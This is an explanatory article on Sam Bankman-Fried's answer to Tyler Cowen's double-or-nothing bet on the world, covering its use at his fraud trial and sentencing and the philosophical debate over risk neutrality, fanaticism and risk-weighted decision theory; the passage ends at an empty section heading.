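# Sam Bankman-Fried's answer to Tyler Cowen's double-or-nothing bet on the world, and the debate over risk neutrality

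## The question, the answer and its use in court

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency. He was also a leading funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He planned to earn as much as he could and give most of it away. Some of the causes he backed appeal especially to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

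On 6 January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in an episode released on 9 March. Cowen asked him whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep taking it. Bankman-Fried defended playing. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His answer became the standard example in a dispute over whether altruists should maximise expected value without regard to risk.

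### The exchange

Before posing the bet, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and Bankman-Fried said he was, according to the official transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Benthamite utilitarianism, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, holds that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Cowen asked about some of the view's odder consequences. He asked why anyone should spend heavily on making existing lives longer if it is cheap to get people to have more children, and Bankman-Fried replied that he found life-extension research uncompelling for exactly that reason. Cowen also asked whether it is fine to eat cows that have lived happily. Bankman-Fried said that in principle it is, though he was a vegan himself.

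Cowen then set up the bet by asking, "Should a Benthamite be risk-neutral with regard to social welfare?" Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving ten people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives. Cowen was asking about welfare, meaning how well everyone's life goes in total. Someone who is risk-neutral about welfare ranks gambles only by their expected welfare, and so considers the risky rescue exactly as good as saving five people for certain. Risk neutrality about money is different, because a second billion dollars may do less good than the first.

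Cowen immediately proposed a bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep on playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried began with one caveat, that he was assuming "noninteracting universes". If the new Earth appeared in our own universe, people from this one might have colonised it eventually anyway, and then the copy would not double the value of what exists. The caveat matters a great deal because the bet is so finely balanced. At 51%, playing beats declining only if a win multiplies value by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96. If the second Earth added only 90% of the first one's value, the bet would be a bad one even for a risk-neutral player.

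Cowen told him to hold all that constant and assume he really would get two Earths. Bankman-Fried raised one more doubt, about how anybody could know the offer was what it seemed, but then dropped it and agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen then asked what chance there was that anything would be left if Bankman-Fried kept playing, and added, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily," and said the paradox might instead lead "into an enormously valuable existence".

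In the transcript, Bankman-Fried never plainly says "yes" to playing, either once or repeatedly. The "yes" he felt strongly about was his answer to the more abstract question before it. But "with one caveat" is how people accept an offer, and after Cowen granted the caveat, Bankman-Fried gave a reason to keep playing and no reason to stop. He can fairly be said to have defended the bet as a hypothetical. The transcript does not show that he would have pressed a real button, because his second doubt was whether such an offer could be trusted.

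Cowen then asked whether Benthamite utilitarianism had any implications he could not accept. Bankman-Fried declined to name a limit, but said he thought the framework became unclear in one place, "which is infinity". He said the mathematics works nicely as long as all the numbers are finite. If infinite happiness is possible, comparisons of expected value start to break down. For example, a 1% chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 99% chance of the same outcome both have infinite expected value, so a person who looks only at expected value cannot prefer the second, though it is obviously better. Cowen recalled that the philosopher Derek Parfit had once told him that nobody has a good account of infinities. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said he did not think this was a reason to ignore them.

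### What happens when the player keeps playing

Let the present Earth be worth 1, and suppose that two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one, four Earths four times as much, and so on. (A rule that gives the value of an outcome of a given size is a value function, and this one is linear.) Declining the bet is then worth 1. Playing once is worth

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02.

A risk-neutral Benthamite therefore plays. If the player wins, the next round stakes both Earths on a 51% chance of four. Playing that round is worth 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 Earths, while stopping is worth 2. The same comparison applies after every win. A player who plans to play *n* rounds ends with 2ⁿ Earths with probability 0.51ⁿ and otherwise with nothing, so the plan's expected value is 1.02ⁿ Earths.

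| Rounds | Earths after winning them all | Chance that anything is left | Expected value, in Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 35 | about 34 billion | about 1 in 17 billion | 2.00 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

The expected value in the last column rises slowly while the chance of survival falls quickly. The expected value takes 35 rounds to double, and by then the world has a one-in-17-billion chance of still existing. The expected value keeps rising because the prize for surviving is large enough to outweigh near-certain extinction.

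There is also no best place to stop. Each extra round raises the expected value by 2%, so it grows without limit as the planned number of rounds increases. But never stopping is the worst plan available, because the chance of winning every round shrinks towards zero. A player who never stops loses everything with probability 1, so the plan is worth nothing. On average, the loss comes at about the second round (1/0.49 ≈ 2.04).

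This is a trap for anyone who decides one round at a time. Playing the next round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so the player keeps playing. Each decision is right by the player's own standard, but together they amount to a plan of never stopping.

Cowen called this a St Petersburg paradox, and the family resemblance is real, but the classical game works differently. In the St Petersburg game a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If tails comes on the first toss the player gets $2, if on the second $4, if on the third $8, and the prize doubles with each further head. The expected value is

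½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet half of all plays pay just $2, and only one in 512 pays $1,024 or more. The puzzle is why hardly anybody would give much for a ticket that is supposedly worth more than any finite sum.

In the St. Petersburg game, the losing toss ends play and the player collects the winnings built up by the run of heads. The player always wins something, and a single play has an infinite expected value. In Cowen's bet, a losing toss wipes out all the earlier winnings. A single round has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, and any fixed number of rounds has a finite expected value. The problem arises because the player is invited to keep playing.

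Bankman-Fried's "not necessarily" is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because the player has some chance, however tiny, of an enormously valuable existence, and the expected value is higher than if the player had declined. If play never ends, the reply is wrong, because the enormously valuable existence he called "the other option" has probability zero. Cowen's wording ("Then you keep on playing the game") is closer to the endless version, and Bankman-Fried did not say when he would stop.

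Bankman-Fried could have said that he would stop at some unspecified point, but that would help less than one might think. Suppose the player has a 1% chance of stopping after each win. This player does not play forever, and the chance of ending with any world at all is about 1 in 97. But the expected value of the plan is infinite, because the 2% expected gain from each round outweighs the 1% chance of stopping. Bankman-Fried had treated infinity as a problem at the edge of his view, but the game he had just defended can produce the kind of infinite quantity he said nobody knew how to handle, even though every prize in it is finite.

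### The coin flip in court

A version of the bet came up in court twenty-one months after the recording, when prosecutors called Caroline Ellison to testify on 10 October 2023. Ellison had run Alameda Research and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off. She had pleaded guilty to charges similar to his and was cooperating with the prosecutors. According to The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023), she said that Bankman-Fried described himself as "truly risk neutral" and was willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads would make it "more than twice as good".

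The remark came out of questions about business. White recounts in *The FTX trial, day five* that Ellison had been worried about borrowing money that lenders could recall at any time and investing it in young companies whose shares could not be sold quickly. She testified that Bankman-Fried was more willing than most people to take such risks if he thought they had "positive EV" (expected value).

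Ellison's bet differs from Cowen's in that the coin is fair, the prize is a better world instead of a second one, and nobody proposes repeated flips. The words "more than" also matter, because on a fair coin a world exactly twice as good gives an expected value of ½ × 2 = 1, the same as not flipping, and a risk-neutral person would have no reason to flip. Weiss (2023), in *FTX was a boys' club*, gives the prize as "twice as good" and describes Bankman-Fried as "happy" to flip. That wording would make him risk-seeking rather than risk-neutral. The version in The Block fits the principle he had professed to Cowen and is probably the better guide to what he meant.

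The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts on 2 November 2023. At the sentencing on 28 March 2024, both sides cited his way of reasoning. His lawyer, Marc Mukasey, offered it in mitigation, saying that Bankman-Fried did not act from malice: "He makes decisions with math in his head" (Axios, *It haunts me every day*). The prosecutor Nicolas Roos called this "troubling", because it meant that if Bankman-Fried thought the mathematics would justify the crime, "he would do it again" (White, *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*).

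Judge Lewis Kaplan sided with Roos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), he accepted that Bankman-Fried was "a math nerd" who looked at decisions in terms of expected value, and he recalled Ellison's testimony about the coin. He said the risk that Bankman-Fried would "do something very bad in the future" was "not a trivial risk at all", and that part of the purpose of the sentence was to disable him for a long time. According to Axios, Kaplan called this line of thought "a leitmotif" of his judgement of the whole case.

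Kaplan changed the bet again when he paraphrased it. In Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*, he describes a man who would flip a coin over life and civilisation on Earth if the chances of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater". This keeps a slight edge in the odds, like Cowen's 51%, but omits the prize of a doubled world. If winning only means that the world survives, the bet has an expected value of about half an Earth, and an expected-value maximiser would refuse it. Anyone who knows the coin flip only from that description will take it for a gambler's compulsion, when it was a claim about how much a better world would be worth.

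Kaplan attributed a second calculation to him. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur* quotes the judge as saying that Bankman-Fried weighed "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability or improbability" against the gain from getting away with it. That is also expected-value reasoning, but a person can do it without caring about anyone else's welfare, whereas a Benthamite has to count the customers' losses in full. His answer about the coin flip is decent evidence that he would accept terrible risks for a large enough gain, but much weaker evidence that he would steal. Whether his beliefs led to the fraud is a separate question. In White's account, Kaplan also based his forecast on Bankman-Fried's persistence, his talent for marketing and his efforts since the collapse to blame other people. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years; the prosecutors had asked for 40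 to 50.

In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) put Kaplan's remark and the podcast passage side by side, and many people have since treated them as one story. In court, though, Kaplan cited the coin flip from Ellison's testimony.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that the three judges called the government's evidence "robust". Bankman-Fried had argued that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The court replied, as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), that he had defrauded customers "as soon as" he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly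 he believed he might return it. On that reasoning, a bet's good expected return was no defence. White records that Kaplan had made a similar point at the sentencing, saying that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not earn a lighter sentence by repaying his victims from the winnings.

In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. One question in the petition is whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in prosecutions of this kind, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The petition was still pending on 23 October, and the government's response was due on 16 November, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

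## The case for taking the bet

There is a serious ethical argument for taking the bet, although Judge Kaplan saw Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip the coin as evidence of a dangerous character. The argument begins with much smaller gambles.

### From ten lives to a whole world

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the chance. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, used this example when Cowen put the 51% bet to him in July 2022 (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen thought this kind of arithmetic works for medium-sized questions, such as whether rent control is a good idea, but fails for very large ones. MacAskill replied that any cut-off would be arbitrary. If the reasoning fails somewhere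 between ten lives and the whole world, he asked, "what exactly is the scale?" The cut-off could be a thousand lives, a million or a billion, but only the number seems to differ between these cases.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends a general version of this thought, called Scale Independence. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every outcome of both becomes twice as valuable, or a billion times as valuable. The principle fails for apples, since the hundredth apple does you less good than the first, but apples matter only because of what they do for people. Wilkinson argues that moral value itself cannot have diminishing returns, because one more unit of value is by definition one unit better.

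The rescue case makes Cowen's bet look better than it is, though. The rescuer's gamble has five times the expected value of the sure thing, while Cowen's has only 2% more than declining. The proper small-scale counterpart is a choice between saving one person for certain and a 51% chance of saving two, and plenty of people would just save the one. If the scale argument is right, they should decline Cowen's bet too, but it gives them no reason to think they were wrong to save the one.

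MacAskill favored following the arithmetic in the rescue case because it would save more lives over time. A thousand rescuers who each take the 51% chance of saving two people will together save about 1,020, instead of 1,000. But a player who loses Cowen's bet has no later rounds to make up the loss.

MacAskill did not want to take the bet himself. He said he would keep one galaxy full of bliss rather than accept an even chance of 20 billion flourishing galaxies. But he thought this choice would be hard to justify, because it seems to require that the future we already have is nearly as valuable as any future could be.

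### Worlds that never meet

A better argument for the bet, which does not depend on averaging over many tries, starts with an imagined planet that is flourishing but so remote that nobody there will ever affect us or hear of us. The value of our own world seems not to depend on whether that planet exists. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a way to greatly improve the hundreds of millions of lives now spent in extreme poverty. Nobody could plausibly call that improvement trivial just because wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago.

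If this is right, each new world adds the same value no matter how many others exist. Value is then linear in the number of worlds, which makes Cowen's bet favourable.

This is also why Bankman-Fried's caveat about "noninteracting universes" matters. The independence argument only works for worlds that don't affect each other.

A person could agree that two worlds are twice as good as one and still not want to gamble. But independence can also apply to gambles, as in a construction by Beckstead and Thomas that fits Cowen's numbers. Suppose an event has a 51% chance of happening, and a distant world that we can't affect will exist only if it does. We can choose whether our own world exists in the same 51% of cases (option A) or in the other 49% (option B).

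| | Event happens (51%) | Event does not happen (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant world, whatever we choose | 1 | 0 |
| Our world under A | 1 | 0 |
| Our world under B | 0 | 1 |
| Total under A | 2 | 0 |
| Total under B | 1 | 1 |

If we ignore the distant world, A is better, because a 51% chance of a good thing beats a 49% chance of the same thing. If the distant world is irrelevant to our choice, A is still better when we include it. Counting both worlds, A is exactly Cowen's bet, and B gives one world for certain, which is what the player gets by declining. So the player should take the bet.

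The argument for taking the bet needs only three premises, and none requires multiplying a value by a probability: a higher chance of the same good is better, unaffected distant worlds are irrelevant, and only the number of worlds matters. The argument works for any chance of winning above 50%, which is also the break-even point for expected value. It applies again after every win, with each world in the argument replaced by two, then four.

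Someone who refuses the bet may reply that they want our world to exist in exactly the cases where the other one does not, so that something survives. The defender will ask whom this benefits, since the people in one world gain nothing from the existence of the other. The main disagreement is probably over whether it matters in itself that there is at least one world. Anyone who thinks it does will reject the second premise. Beckstead and Thomas leave some room for this view. They use the construction against theories that imply we should turn down a trillion times more lives at a trillion times the probability, but they allow that "modest violations" of independence might be acceptable, and preferring a 49% chance to a 51% chance looks fairly modest.

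### The devil's trades

The usual objection to the bet is that this kind of reasoning leads to near-certain ruin. Beckstead and Thomas show that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Their paper sets out the drawbacks of every position and does not defend betting the world, though Beckstead headed Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation before FTX collapsed.

In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

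| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends the whole series of trades, which implies giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory rejects one of the trades, however large the devil makes the prize, which implies passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket as better than the one before but the last as no better than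 the first, which violates the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A risk-neutral Benthamite is reckless because, if every happy life adds the same value, a large enough number of lives can justify a gamble with any chance of success, however small. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities. One will save one life for certain, and the other has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so an expected-value maximiser chooses it and lets the one person die.

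Most people find that absurd, but timid theories also have absurd results. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving lives is never better than this, however many lives it would save. Now suppose an engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. That is plainly an improvement. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Each step was clearly an improvement, yet the timid theory implies that the resulting 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than the original raffle.

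Recklessness also makes it harder to treat infinite rewards as a marginal case, as Bankman-Fried did. If a tiny chance of a very long life is better than any sure thing, then the same chance of an endless life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas therefore argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward.

The trilemma gives Cowen's bet only limited support. The devil's deal multiplies the prize by ten for a 0.1% loss of probability, while Cowen's doubles it for a 49% loss. A person can accept the devil's deal and refuse Cowen's without being timid, for example by always demanding a much bigger prize before risking the world. The trilemma mostly helps defenders answer the objection that their reasoning leads to near-certain ruin after enough steps. That objection is not decisive, because a transitive theory can avoid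 this outcome only by being timid.

### Wilkinson's argument and Russell's reply

Wilkinson goes further and argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. The argument he finds most convincing, the Indology objection, concerns what we do not know about the distant past. He chose the name because archaeologists know relatively little about the ancient Indus Valley.

Wilkinson shows that a long shot can become the better choice even for someone who prefers a safe option, if they are uncertain enough about how much good or bad there was in some remote place. Once they add this unknown background value to both options, the long shot has at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and almost all of them accept that the dominant option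 is better.

So the cautious person must choose the long shot while they don't know what happened in the Indus Valley. If they looked it up, whatever they found would be a fixed fact that doesn't affect how the options compare, so they would go back to the safe option. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd to choose the long shot when you already know that any answer would change your mind, and more absurd than fanaticism.

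Russell (2021) replies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics have the same problem. Fanaticism implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any prize they could pay. If there are two separate games of this kind and the second pays slightly more, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But once the second game has been played, the player would rather have a ticket for the first than whatever finite prize they won. The fanatic therefore also makes a choice that they would reverse whatever the result, so Wilkinson cannot use the principle against cautious people without giving up fanaticism as well.

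Russell's related objection to the independence argument bears more directly on Cowen's bet. Let game W create 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with the St Petersburg probabilities. Games X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either X or Y. If distant events are irrelevant, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

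But one extra coin can link the games. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, they swap. If W creates 4 lives, then X and Y create 1 and 7, for a total of 8, the same as two copies of W. The totals match however the coins land, so the two pairs are equally good after all. So if only the number of lives matters, independence cannot hold for all gambles.

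This objection does not refute the argument for a single round. The contradiction arises only in games with infinitely many possible outcomes, and one round of Cowen's bet has two. The table above requires only a version of independence limited to finite gambles, and that version is consistent. Russell grants this, but asks why anyone should believe the limited version once the general one has failed, since the same intuition supports both. That question is fair and should lower confidence in the argument somewhat. The objection matters more for open-ended play, where the possible prizes have no upper limit.

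In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends an independence argument of this type against Russell and finds it still compelling. Russell reaches no verdict, because every consistent view he finds has strange consequences.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots, from fairly fanatical to fairly cautious, and rules out only the extremes. If he is right, a person could rationally accept or refuse a bet that stakes everything on a one-in-17-billion chance.

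### What a win would have to offer

People may be horrified by the bet partly because they imagine too small a prize. A win would have to add as much value as a loss would destroy, including the value of the whole future. MacAskill raised this with Cowen, who agreed that the future doubles too. Doubling the number of people on the present Earth would add far too little. A large enough prize might be a world where nobody ages, hardly anybody suffers and everyone is much wiser. Someone who would never stake the world for a larger population might at least hesitate before refusing that prize.

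After a few wins, it becomes hard to imagine what another doubling would consist of. One defence of the bet is that the player would soon reach a world so good that no prize could justify a further risk, and would stop there. This is a sensible reason to stop, but it abandons the independence argument, which holds that each new flourishing world adds as much value as the last. It also doesn't answer people who doubt the method itself. They may find no error in the calculation and still dislike a rule that concentrates all the value in an ever less likely outcome. If they are not sure that maximising expected value is correct, they may reasonably decline to risk the universe on it.

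Accepting one round at 51% does not commit anyone to playing forever, since a player can decide in advance to stop after one. Someone might also think that a second Earth is worth as much as the first but that a billionth is worth far less. A player who accepted because of the independence argument has a harder time stopping, since the same argument applies after every win. Better odds only delay the problem. When MacAskill said he would need a wider margin than 51 to 49, Cowen offered him 90 to 10, played 200 times. The chance of surviving all 200 rounds is about 1 in 1.4 billion.

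The argument also assumes that the player knows the odds and will get the prize. The edge is so thin that even a small doubt can reverse the answer. Suppose there is a 2% chance that whoever offers the bet will destroy everything even if the player wins. The chance of ending up with two Earths then falls from 51% to 49.98%, and a risk-neutral player should refuse. Bankman-Fried set this kind of doubt aside in the hypothetical, but he would have had to estimate it for a real offer.

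## The case for refusing the bet

When Cowen put the bet to MacAskill four months before FTX collapsed, he gave his own view that "no way should you do it", according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript. He then offered 200 rounds, each with a 90% chance of winning. Playing them all would almost certainly destroy the world, although the expected value is roughly 10⁵¹ Earths.

Most people share Cowen's reaction, but defending it is harder. Every reason for refusing the bet has awkward consequences in other cases, and some reasons that justify refusing at a 51% chance of winning no longer do so at 90%.

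MacAskill, for example, wants better odds because he gives some weight to many moral views, and not all of them favour doubling the world. When the chance of winning is 51%, very little doubt of this kind is enough to justify refusing. Suppose a player is 95% sure that a second Earth doubles the value of what exists and 5% sure that it adds nothing. If we can measure both views on one scale, a win is worth 1.95 Earths on average, just under the 1.96 needed to justify playing. If the chance of winning were 90%, the player would have to be about 89% sure that the second Earth adds nothing to justify refusing.

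### If two Earths are not twice as good

The simplest reason to refuse the bet is that value grows more slowly than size. Suppose the world's value is its size raised to some power *a*, and an empty universe is worth zero. If *a* is 1, two Earths are twice as good as one, but if *a* is less than 1, each extra Earth adds less value than the one before.

| Power *a* | Value of two Earths | Lowest chance of winning worth accepting |
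|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 1.96 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 0.15 | 1.11 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 1.02 | 98% |

Refusing at 51% therefore requires only slightly diminishing returns, while refusing at 90% requires the extreme view that a second Earth adds no more than about a ninth of the value of the first. With a power function, the choice also doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so a player who accepts one round at 90% should accept all 200.

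Better odds make this problem worse. In *St. Petersburg Demon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a demon is about to create a universe with ten happy people. He offers to double the number each time you roll three dice, but if all three come up six, a 1 in 216 chance, he creates nobody. Someone who counts every life equally never stops rolling, and will probably have lost everything within 150 rolls. The puzzle made its author less confident that twice as many people are twice as valuable. But mildly diminishing returns don't solve the problem, because anyone whose *a* is above about 0.007 also keeps rolling.

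A value function that grows more slowly, such as a logarithm, would make the player stop. But Constantin points out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that whoever runs the game can then offer prizes that grow faster than by doubling, and the problem returns. The only sure protection is a bounded value function, which has a ceiling that no world can exceed. At any fixed odds short of certainty, a player with such a function eventually stops. With a 90% chance of winning, no prize is worth the risk once the world has more than 90% of the greatest possible value.

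But a ceiling may take effect only after many rounds. Suppose *N* Earths are worth *N* ÷ (1 + *N*/1,000,000). A thousand Earths are then worth 999, but no number of Earths is ever worth a million. At 51%, a player who values worlds this way stops after winning 15 rounds, with 32,768 Earths. The chance of getting that far is about 1 in 24,000. This player avoids the absurdity of playing forever but still almost certainly destroys the world. They would refuse the first round only if the formula used a number below 49 instead of a million.

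MacAskill attributed his preference for one blissful galaxy over a 50% chance of 20 billion to "very rapid diminishing returns to value". His preference implies that 20 billion galaxies are less than twice as good as one. If value follows a power function, the exponent *a* must be below 0.03, as in the table's last row, and a person with that function would refuse a double-or-nothing bet unless the chance of winning were at least about 98%.

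MacAskill worries that refusing implies that the future we already have is near the maximum possible value. This is a strong objection to his own choice about the galaxies, but a weaker one to declining Cowen's original offer. Someone who declines that offer only has to believe that two Earths are less than 1.96 times as good as one, which doesn't require value to have a maximum. The objection does apply to people who say they would refuse at 51% whatever the prize, because they have to think that the world already has more than half the value it could ever have.

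One reason to believe in diminishing returns, apart from wanting to escape the bet, is repetition. *Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* imagines a universe that already contains every possible flourishing mind in every possible kind of bliss, and suggests that another copy of any of them would add almost nothing. This is plausible for exact copies, but a universe with a second Earth would still be far from containing every possible flourishing mind.

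Another reason to refuse the bet comes from population ethics. If every life worth living adds its full value, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a utopia. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell wants a theory on which utopia is better than both Parfit's enormous drab world and a barren rock. Chappell thinks the best hope is a variable value view, on which the value of an extra life depends on how many others there are. Another possibility is perfectionism, which gives special importance to excellent lives. Chappell's *Value Holism* develops the underlying idea that we cannot value each part in isolation and then add up the results.

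Refusing the bet because each extra world adds less value than the last means giving up the assumption that made the bet attractive, that a world's value doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere. A person who learned of billions of flourishing planets in distant galaxies would then have to care much less about whether humanity survives. That seems a lot to accept to escape a hypothetical, though someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion may have already given up that assumption.

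### Risk aversion without diminishing returns

Benthamites cannot use these arguments, because they value extra happiness the same however much already exists. But they may not have to be risk-neutral. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that utilitarianism ranks outcomes, and that we need a further theory to rank gambles between them. If he is right, Bankman-Fried's firm "yes" to Cowen's question about risk neutrality does not follow from being a Benthamite.

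Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky trip has an expected value of 50, about 2% more than the safe one, the same margin as in one round of Cowen's bet. Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally choose the 49, even though later birds matter as much to her as earlier ones.

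The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory that permits this choice, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the worse outcomes count for more.

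Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this with a choice between a dull job worth 4 and a place at a risky start-up. The start-up is worth at least 1 even if it fails. There is an 80% chance of getting 3 more than that, a 30% chance of 2 more again, and a 1% chance of a final 1. Its expected value is

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so a risk-neutral person joins the start-up. With the squared weights, the total is

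1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

and the dull job is clearly better.

Cowen's bet offers a 51% chance of two Earths and a 49% chance of an outcome worth nothing. If the player weights the chance of winning by squaring it, accepting a round scores 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52, while declining scores 1. The player therefore refuses, even though they value the second Earth as much as the first.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, distinguishes this from diminishing returns and stresses that a person can be cautious in either way or both. A pair of choices that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais shows the difference. Some people prefer a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people may prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of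 the small one. An expected-value maximiser would have the first preference only if the large benefit were less than twice as good as the small one, and the second only if it were more than twice as good, so no value function fits both. Defenders of the orthodox theory conclude that such people are confused, while Buchak concludes that they reasonably care about certainty.

Cowen's second offer, at 90%, is a problem here too. One round scores 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, which is better than declining. Taken as a single gamble, the 200 rounds score 1.62²⁰⁰, or about 10⁴², so the player should accept a 1-in-1.4-billion chance of survival. Someone far more cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*⁷, would refuse at 90%. But as long as every chance gets some weight and every Earth counts in full, a large enough prize will always make the gamble worth taking. Buchak's theory lets a Benthamite decline the bet Bankman-Fried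 defended, but it does not rule out recklessness.

It also has a much stranger consequence. The worst outcome in Cowen's bet is an empty universe, but humanity might instead survive for a very long time in misery. Pettigrew imagines a happy future in which ten billion people flourish for a billion years, and a miserable one that is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. The most likely future by far is a middling one, worth very little by comparison. A donor can support either a charity that reduces the risk of extinction or one that works towards a peaceful end to humanity.

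A risk-neutral donor supports the first charity, because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. Suppose instead that the donor is moderately risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵. (With this weighting, Sheila would value a 50% chance of 100 species at about 35 for certain.) The weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now gets almost five times as much weight, so the donor should pay for the peaceful end.

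On these numbers, the world as it stands has negative value. If winning Cowen's bet doubles whatever future we were going to have, even a miserable one, this player would still refuse the bet, but would rather lose it than decline it. People who appeal to caution are unlikely to have this preference in mind.

Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the utilitarian assumptions instead. The result also depends on the values he chose. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the same donor would go back to preventing extinction.

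Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that a donor who fears a miserable future should work on its causes directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. They add that people are unlikely to die out voluntarily, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably promote war or environmental collapse, which could make a miserable future more likely. This is a good answer to the practical proposal, but a weaker one to the thought experiment, in which everything simply disappears.

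### Ignoring very small chances

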